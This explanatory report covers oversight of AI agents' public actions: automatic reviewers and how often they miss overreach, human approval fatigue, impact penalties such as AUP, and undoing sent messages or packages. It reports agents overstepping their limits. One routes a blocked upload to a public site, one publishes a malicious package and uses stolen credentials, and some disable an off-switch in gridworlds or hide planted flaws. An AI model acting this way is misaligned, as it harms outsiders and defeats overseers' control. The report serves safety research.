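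In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this before the report became public and asked the user what to do. Anthropic has described this kind of "persistence" elsewhere.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that it is not a guarantee.

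In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Anthropic has published test results only for Claude Code, so the change extends automatic review to ordinary correspondence without published evidence of how well it works on messages.

### Why the error rates differ so much

| Test of automatic reviewers | Bad actions missed | Good actions stopped |
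|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not measured |
| 253 actions from 128 ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| The same requests with three products, November 2026 | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |
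| Recorded actions from that test, with the scope stated | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. The test used requests with clear goals but unclear limits, such as which of several similar items the agent might delete. The 81% covers everything the agent did, including actions that the product did not send for review. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the bad actions that it reviewed.

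Anthropic's 52 cases came instead from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so each was bad enough for a person to notice. The sample is also small, and is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the different workloads and see no contradiction. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had already warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

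Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, give the best explanation of why reviewers miss out-of-scope actions. They ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. For 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old test files. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't include that limit.

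They then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex, and false alarms fell too. Using stronger reviewing models had not brought consistent improvement. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

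Much of what seems like poor judgement by the reviewer therefore comes from missing instructions. A model reviewer has only what the user wrote, whereas people who approve their own agent's actions know what they meant. This is the human reviewer's main advantage, and it is greatest when the request is vague. The result also supports writing down the full scope of a permission, as the maintainers did for their assistant. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, though, because Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, and a real user would forget something.

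The results also varied between runs. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its reviewer, judging the same 24 three times, missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Yang and colleagues also want designers to decide what should happen when an action is unauthorised but seems harmless. Many unwanted messages would fit that description.

### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them bad

Percentages hide how rare bad actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are bad and 9,980 are fine.

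| Reviewer and assumed rates | Bad actions stopped | Bad actions let through | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who stops 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 | Unknown |
| Person after 50 prompts, who stops 5% | 1 | 19 | Unknown |
| Model with 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 |
| Model with 5.7% misses and 0.4% false alarms | 18.9 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Model with 81% misses and 31.9% false alarms | 3.8 | 16.2 | 3,184 |

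With the middle set of rates, the model stops about 57 actions, roughly seven in ten of them by mistake. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try once more after a false alarm. But if the software sent all 57 to a person, that person would learn that most alarms are false and might start approving even the actions that were rightly stopped.

The last row is a worst case because it treats all 10,000 actions as if they came from ambiguous requests. Real work would fall between the rows, depending on how clearly the operator wrote the task. The rows for people are optimistic in one respect. At 16 seconds a decision, the median for Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, a person would need about 45 hours to review all 10,000 actions and would pass the fiftieth prompt within the first 15 minutes.

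### Few gates, or one before every public action?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for few approval gates by comparing two imaginary guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The first reviewer reads all five, but by the three-hundredth harmless request the second is approving out of habit and lets a bad action through. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with this argument, as are the users who switch prompts off.

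The case for asking before every public action is that a bad email or post harms a stranger, who had no say in the decision and can't undo it. If an agent damages a private file, the harm falls on the operator, who may have a backup.

For many agents, the two positions lead to the same design. The project's assistant might make 250 tool calls a day but may send at most five emails. If it could read, search and draft without approval, Ana could review all five emails in under three minutes, even if each took the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' best prompt required. She would also stay far below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers stopped almost nothing.

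The positions conflict when sending messages is most of the job. If a support agent writes 200 replies a day, reviewing them would take nearly two hours, and the reviewer would not be paying attention for much of that time. In that case, the operator does better to let software allow routine replies within a written scope and reserve human approval for public posts, new recipients and anything that goes to many people at once. The operator may have to build this system, because *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability and user control.

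But fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. The people in Yan's second group answered ten prompts instead of 18, yet approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. The model had referred all seven of those actions to them, and they approved nearly half. If the software had refused everything the model referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Automatic refusal may be better for public posts, where a delay usually does little harm and a mistake can do a stranger a lot.

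The stage at which a person reviews the work also matters. People reject plans far more often than single commands, so for a job such as telling charities about a new tool, Ana could review the list of recipients and every draft together. Her approval would still have to apply to each message separately, so that the agent couldn't add a thirteenth charity to a list of twelve.

Both a model and a person can review an agent's action before it goes ahead. The model is better at spotting a leaked password in the two-hundredth message, while the person is more likely to know that a recipient has already asked the project to stop writing. Even Anthropic, which argues that auto mode is safer than typical manual review, advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

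Operators can also test whether the reviewer is still reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in what the reviewer sees and rotating people between tasks. Ben could occasionally slip in a draft with the wrong recipient, which the mail tool would block even if Ana approved it. If she did approve it, the maintainers would know that the approval step had stopped working, and no stranger would have received the email.

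The same paper recommends that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the output. In most products, though, the user who wants a sales pitch sent is also the one who approves it, and a better approval prompt won't make that user refuse.

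## Can an agent be made to prefer actions with small side effects?

Permissions, data labels and approval gates can stop an agent from taking an action it has already chosen, but they don't change what it chooses. Some researchers have tried to make agents prefer whichever way of finishing a task disturbs less of the world, even when nobody has listed what they mustn't disturb.

This work began in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but would also have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else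 the robot might damage. Anthropic's list of prohibitions for the test that produced the Philadelphia murder tip had the same weakness.

### A price on change

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. Researchers also call the technique impact regularization. Its general form is:

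score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

The baseline is the state from which the penalty measures change. The weight λ (lambda) sets how large the penalty is for a given change. At λ = 0 the agent ignores side effects, and if λ is high enough it does nothing.

The penalty is a substitute for the designer's actual concern, harm to others. As Amodei and colleagues point out, nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They expect side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to spoil something than improve it.

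In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein developed the idea for AI far more powerful than today's. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would be penalised for shifting the likely values of these quantities from what they would be if nobody had ever turned it on. An AI could hardly seize control of the world without disturbing many of them, but a cruel email to one person would disturb almost none. Limiting an agent's correspondence therefore requires a much finer measure.

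Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for influence it holds but doesn't use, as when a cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. This resembles least privilege, since an unused permission to publish would count against the agent. But empowerment, the best-known measure of influence, reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much it can change them. Under this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single yes-or-no choice, and a "Publish" button would count the same whether ten people or ten million read the page.

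### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent earns reward for reaching a square elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can no longer return to its starting state. An agent penalised for that change takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, a fault called interference.

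The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

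*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the software has to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two. Otherwise, an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase would still be intact when the software compared the outcomes.

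Krakovna and colleagues scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the fault as 0. When they used their own distance measure, the starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi test, and the standard version with the inaction baseline scored 0 on the vase test. The stepwise inaction baseline did well on both. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 on the two tests, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty.

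The same faults could appear in the software project's assistant.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares | Possible fault in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world now and when the assistant started | It locks the issue tracker, because users' new comments change it |
| Inaction | The world now and if the assistant had never acted | It answers a user in public, collects its reward and deletes the answer |
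| Stepwise inaction | This action and doing nothing now | It gets no penalty back for repairing an earlier mistake |

### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance from the baseline. One simple measure is how easily the agent could get back to it. Krakovna and colleagues write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can, and in one version it falls as the number of steps grows. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

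Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent might want to reach. If s is the current state, b the baseline and N the number of possible states, the distance is:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For every possible state x, the software calculates how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It ignores states that have become easier to reach, then averages the losses.

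Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a task where the agent must push a box out of its way. Pushing it sideways is irreversible, but pushing it into a corner rules out many more later positions. The simple measure scored 0 with all three baselines because it gives both moves the maximum penalty. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three. However, calculating it exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

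### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures side effects using goals instead of states. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them.

For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. "No-op" means doing nothing for one step. The calculation is:

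penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

scale = Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

score = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the designer's choice of units for the auxiliary rewards. The method relies on a guess that breaking things affects the agent's ability to achieve many different goals at once. If that guess is right, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will also tend to preserve whatever the designer forgot to mention.

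Turner and colleagues tested this guess in five gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. All the AUP agents in the table could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

| Fault to avoid | No penalty | AUP, starting state | AUP, inaction | AUP, stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
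| Disabling its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

The default was 30 auxiliary goals, but five were enough. That supports the guess, at least in these worlds, because five random goals are unlikely to include anything like "don't damage the crate". But implementation details matter. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, every penalty with a starting-state baseline passed.

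AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. AUP would also penalise a mail agent for opening a second webmail account after the first rejected an address, because the new account would add to the agent's abilities.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built the game SafeLife to test such methods in larger worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) cautioned that AUP and a related measure needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

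Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for making grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells. They trained a neural network to compress each screen of the game into a single number, which was not chosen to represent green cells. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large.

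| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Make grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These results are impressive for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But the researchers tested each agent on the levels where it had trained, and the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough. To their surprise, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. SafeLife also suits AUP better than correspondence does, because the green cells share a small world with the agent, so destroying them affects what it can do next. A stranger who receives a bad email may have no further effect on the agent.

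### Draft, email or publish?

Suppose the software project's assistant has found a way to avoid a crash until the maintainers fix it. It can save an explanation as a draft, email it to the user who reported the crash, or publish it on the project's blog. Publishing earns the highest task reward because it reaches everyone with the same problem.

The maintainers choose two auxiliary goals. One is to save as much of the day's sending allowance as possible for other users. The other is to keep the fault's details private until the repair is ready, because an attacker might exploit them. All the numbers are invented. If the assistant does nothing, each goal has a value of 10, so the scale is 20.

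| Action | Task reward | Sending allowance | Privacy | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the reporter | 0.7 | 9 | 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.15 |
| Publish | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0.40 |

The score for emailing at λ = 2 is 0.7 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.40. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Action | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
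| Save a draft | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| Email the reporter | 0.55 | **0.40** | −0.05 |
| Publish | **0.60** | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The assistant publishes at λ = 1, emails at λ = 2 and saves a draft at λ = 5. Emailing overtakes publishing at λ = 1.2, and drafting overtakes emailing at about λ = 3.3. Drafting always beats doing nothing, which scores 0.

The result depends just as much on the auxiliary goals. Each row below changes the goals but leaves the task rewards alone.

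| Auxiliary goals | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | Publish | Email | Draft |
| Disk space replaces privacy, and no action affects it | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| A third goal, leaving the reporter undisturbed, falls from 10 to 2 if the assistant emails | Publish | Publish | Draft |
| Eight more goals, each worth 10, that no action affects | Publish | Publish | Publish |
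| Informing many users replaces privacy: worth 2 after doing nothing or drafting, 3 after emailing, 10 after publishing | Email | Email | Draft |

If disk space replaces privacy as a goal, publishing has no penalty. The third goal, protecting the reporter's inbox, has the unwanted effect of making publishing more attractive. The eight irrelevant goals raise the scale from 20 to 100, which cuts every penalty to a fifth. In the last row, AUP penalises publishing for doing something useful because it counts any change in ability.

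### Why a libel can cost the same as a routine reply

Reachability is a poor way to compare emails because a sent email can never be unsent. For example, a mail tool that can send only a routine reply and a libel, each at most once, has four possible states: it has sent neither, only the reply, only the libel, or both. At first, the assistant can reach all four. Sending the reply first rules out "neither" and "only the libel", while sending the libel first rules out "neither" and "only the reply". Either message makes two of the four states unreachable, so without discounting for time, relative reachability gives each a penalty of 0.5.

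Adding the victim's reputation to the description of the world may not help. If the libel always ruins that reputation and nothing else does, there are now eight conceivable states, but the assistant could still reach only four, and each message still rules out two of those four. The penalty falls to 0.25 for both messages.

Relative reachability counts the options an agent loses, so it would distinguish the messages only if the libel also reduced the assistant's own options. The victim might maintain another project and stop accepting the assistant's code. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from people. That could add a large penalty for ruining a reputation, but only if somebody told the software that reputations matter.

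AUP with random auxiliary goals has the same problem. Swapping the labels "reply" and "libel" changes nothing in this small model, so the two messages have equal penalties on average. Random goals worked in the gridworlds partly because the bad side effects there, such as a crate stuck in a corner, left the agent with fewer possible futures than the safe action did.

In the real cases, AUP would probably have prevented harm only by accident, if at all. It might have penalised MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh if the agent expected other maintainers to reject its code as a result, but it would not have penalised the agent for the hours Shambaugh spent answering. Rob Pike's anger also did not take away any of the AI Village agents' tools or options until the organisers stepped in.

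A designer could add a goal such as "people we write to remain willing to hear from us". In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest the related method of training an agent on several relevant tasks and using what it has learned about them as auxiliary goals. An assistant that had learned to get helpful answers from users might then avoid annoying them. But it would still have little reason to protect people whose answers it didn't need, and the designer would again have to think of what to protect.

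Armstrong and Levinstein saw a different problem with messages. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an advanced AI had written something, and this might affect economic policy or the development of AI. If so, there may be no value of λ at which the AI can say something useful without having a large impact. One of their solutions is to leave the message's content out of the penalty, so that the penalty blocks only the AI's other ways of influencing the world. They warn that the message itself could still be very dangerous. For an assistant that writes emails, the exemption would cover most of the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

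They also warn that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. A thousand assistants could each incur an acceptable penalty for sending Pike one thank-you note.

### Silence, corrections and the choice of λ

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) lists further problems, most of which also arise with correspondence.

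Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will crash, so a baseline of inaction includes the crash. Similarly, a user might ask the assistant whether it is safe to install a release that the assistant knows will delete their files. The impact penalty would apply to a warning but not to silence. The maintainers could choose a different default, such as passing urgent questions to a person, but they would have to decide in advance which questions are urgent.

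Offsetting is sometimes what an operator wants. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so the agent should close it. Likewise, if the assistant invites a user to a call about a crash and then finds the cause without their help, it should cancel the invitation. The inaction baseline rewards this tidying up but also rewards undoing the task itself, while stepwise inaction rewards neither. Lindner and colleagues propose working out which later events are consequences of completing the task, so that the agent leaves those alone and can undo the rest. They acknowledge this is still difficult for tasks without a clear end.

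The simulations used to catch delayed effects can also mislead. In AUP's simulations, the agent does nothing after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump as if the agent couldn't prepare to land. An email saying "I'll send you the repaired file tomorrow" would look like a broken promise, because the simulated agent never sends the file.

Better predictions can make an agent too cautious. If it could trace all the consequences of its small actions, it would find that almost everything it does changes the future. For example, an ordinary reply might cause its reader to miss a train. If every email has a large predicted impact, the agent either stops writing or needs such a low λ that the penalty no longer restrains harmful messages. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, because random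 disturbances would then largely cancel out.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. In their example, a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If a penalty on messages counted words or readers, a two-line libel sent to one employer would receive a smaller penalty than a long, accurate manual published for everyone.

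Designers often choose λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the worked example, lowering λ from 5 straight to 1 would take the assistant from saving drafts to publishing, and the maintainer would miss the range in which it sends one email.

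Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a person. For outgoing messages, that seems better than using the penalty to choose actions automatically. A rough impact score could determine which drafts wait for Ana's review, and a mistake in the score would often waste half a minute of her time instead of harming a stranger. This would not catch harmful messages that score low.

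### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

AUP needs a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, and a language model has none ready to use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from other models, which they call overseers. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among actions that the agent proposes:

1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. One of them must be a safe default, such as deferring to a person.
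2. Each overseer scores every action.
3. The penalty for an action is Σ |q_i(action) − q_i(default)|, where q_i is the score from overseer i.
4. The software picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
5. After seeing whether the choice was harmful, the software adjusts λ.

The adjustment sets λ using a target rate of harmful actions, α, which the operator chooses. After each action, the software adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target rate of one in twenty.

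Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm rate can't stay above the target in the long run, even if someone chooses the situations to defeat the system. The maximum excess is inversely proportional to the number of actions. If λ started at 0 and the agent always chose the default once λ reached 0.9, the rate could exceed the target by at most 4 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.4 points after 1,000. The proof assumes that the default is harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that the software learns the true result of each action.

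The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each fault, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough repair. Ten overseers running Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each repair after seeing only four random files from the project. The least thorough repair was the default.

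| Method | Chosen repairs with a planted flaw | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target the agent repaired only about half as many faults as it did without a penalty. Nearly half of the thorough repairs contained no planted flaw, so better overseers could have prevented much of this loss. The formula may also have contributed, because it penalises a repair that the overseers consider much better than the default as heavily as one they consider much worse.

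The other main test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, the target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, AUP with a fixed λ did 88 units of harm and the new method did 61. In winter, AUP explored 19 squares and did 19 units of harm, while the new method explored 36 squares and did 55 units of harm. Across both seasons, the new method did slightly more harm, 116 units compared with 107. An adjustable λ lets an agent do more when the risk is low, but these two runs don't show that it is safer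 overall.

For messages, the main advantage of overseers is that an operator can ask them about recipients in plain words. Suppose three overseers score whether a message is true, fair to the people it names and welcome to its recipient. They give a draft 0.9 on each question, a routine reply 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and a libellous post 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 for the reply and 2.3 for the libel. If the reply is 0.5 more useful to the agent than a draft and the libel is 0.8 more useful, any λ between about 0.35 and 5 permits the reply and rules out the libel. But if the overseers miss the libel and its penalty is only 0.1, λ has to reach 8 to stop it, and at that level the agent can't send routine replies either.

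The automatic reviewers described earlier make similar judgements, but they produce only a yes or no. Here, an action's usefulness can outweigh moderate concern if it is great enough. This trade-off makes sense when the risk is to the operator's own files, but it is harder to defend when the operator benefits and somebody else is harmed.

The need to learn the result of every action is a greater obstacle. In the SWE-bench test, the software was told immediately whether the chosen repair contained a planted flaw. An operator may never learn that an email was unwelcome, and Anthropic took 72 days to find its false murder tip. The proof allows for delays of limited length and for random errors in the feedback, but when annoyed recipients stay silent, the errors all go in one direction. The software would count those emails as harmless and keep lowering λ, making the assistant less cautious.

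The target also permits some harm. At 5%, an assistant that sends five emails a day could send a harmful one every four days and stay within the limit. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should accompany checks on individual actions.

### Side effects in office work

How well a penalty works depends on how well side effects are measured. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) proposes a measure for language-model agents. Its benchmark, SABENCH, contains 201 simulated tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the changes the user has authorised, and software counts every other change, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered email as read.

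Eleven models each attempted every task once. They achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs but made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. In 7.6% of runs, someone outside the organisation could have seen the unauthorised change. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also commented on a related internal ticket. Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved about 88% of goals, but GPT-5.4 made such changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

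Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. Every model had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, such as when a user asked it to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two. The models still acted before asking in 38.8% of ambiguous runs. On clear requests, the rate of unauthorised changes was 8.4%.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tests whether a stronger instruction changes what agents choose. On 115 of the riskier tasks, three models were told to stop and ask before making any external change or changing anything the user hadn't named.

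| Model | Unauthorised external changes, before and after | Goals achieved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2%, 0.0% | 95.7%, 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.7%, 3.5% | 93.9%, 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 14.8%, 1.7% | 97.4%, 84.3% |

One added instruction produced this large improvement, without any auxiliary goals. In real use, a person could answer the agent's question, so the agent would probably complete some of the goals it missed here. But between 5% and 12% of runs still included an unauthorised change, and these models were not blocked partway through a task, which is when agents have been most likely to ignore instructions.

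A developer could subtract SABENCH's count of side effects from an agent's reward in training, with extra weight for changes that outsiders see. This penalty would cover the AI Village's unrequested emails if the task specified whom the agents could write to. It wouldn't cover a false or insulting reply to the right person, because the software checks which message the agent answered, not what it wrote. Three human judges reached no clear majority on whether 28 of 106 changes were side effects, though they agreed with the software on 72 of the other 78.

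Most operators can't add a penalty to a model's training, because the developer controls that training. Developers already use related methods, such as written norms about side effects, and researchers have trained models to prefer weaker tools. An operator could instead apply a penalty when the agent runs, as Overman and Bayati do. The agent would propose a draft, an email and a public comment, and software would choose among them. Overman and Bayati report only experiments, not use in a product. In the public documents compared earlier, the only controls that makers of agent products describe are tool lists, permissions, approval prompts and automatic reviewers. A company could use an impact penalty in training without mentioning it, so those documents don't show whether any deployed agent has one.

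## Can a public action be delayed, limited in number or taken back?

Relative reachability gives every sent email the same penalty because nobody can unsend it. In practice, an operator whose agent has just sent the wrong email needs to know whether anyone can delete it, whether a correction would help, and what the recipient has already done in response.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

People call an action reversible when someone can delete the record of it or repair its consequences, or when the people it affected can return to their earlier situation. An action can be reversible in one of these senses but not the others.

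| Action | Deleting the record | Repairing the consequences | What people can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a user | Rarely possible after a few seconds | A correction works if the user hasn't acted yet | The time spent reading, and any secret it revealed |
| Blog post | Possible on the site, but not in feeds and archives | A correction reaches only some of the readers | A named person's standing with the other readers |
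| Wiki edit | Anyone can restore the text; the history usually keeps the edit | Usually easy, unless someone relied on the text | The time of the volunteer who repaired it |
| Software package | Possible on the public index, but not on computers that installed it | Each user has to remove it and replace any exposed passwords | The privacy of data it copied |
| False tip to the police | Up to the police | A retraction works if it arrives before they act | A detective's hours, or a family's hopes |

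Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: the state must be fully recorded, whoever took the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Under these conditions, a public message counts as irreversible even if its sender can delete it.

Restoring an old copy can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring a saved version erased changes someone else had made since. An agent that undid its wiki edit by restoring last week's page would also remove a week of volunteers' corrections.

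### An hour on the Python package index

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In that time, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package copied the company's credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

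PyPI's removal of the package prevented further installations, but it did not delete the copies on the 15 systems or cancel the stolen credentials. Only the security company could cancel the credentials, and it had to learn of the theft first. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and sent notices about this and two other intrusions on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had noticed anything.

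An hour is quick for a withdrawal, but the small number of victims is probably due more to the package's obscurity than to that speed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package, after a token leaked. The first report arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI took another 72 to quarantine the project, which stops people from installing it. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads, or nearly 800 a minute. At that rate, even a five-minute response would have come after almost 4,000 downloads.

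### Acting before release

Since withdrawal does so little for people who already have the message or package, operators get more from controls that work before release.

| Device | Mistake it can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Wrong text or recipient, if a person reads it | Somebody has to send every message |
| Queue with a delay | A fault that someone notices soon after the agent acts | Every recipient waits, including those with urgent problems |
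| Small audience first | Errors that readers recognise and report | The first readers suffer the error, and the rest wait |
| Daily quota | Loops and floods | Useful messages wait on a busy day |
| Rehearsal on a copy of the service | Wrong settings, duplicates, unexpected recipients | Somebody has to build the copy and keep it current |
| Expiring credential | An agent left running, or a stolen token used later | The agent may stop halfway through a job |

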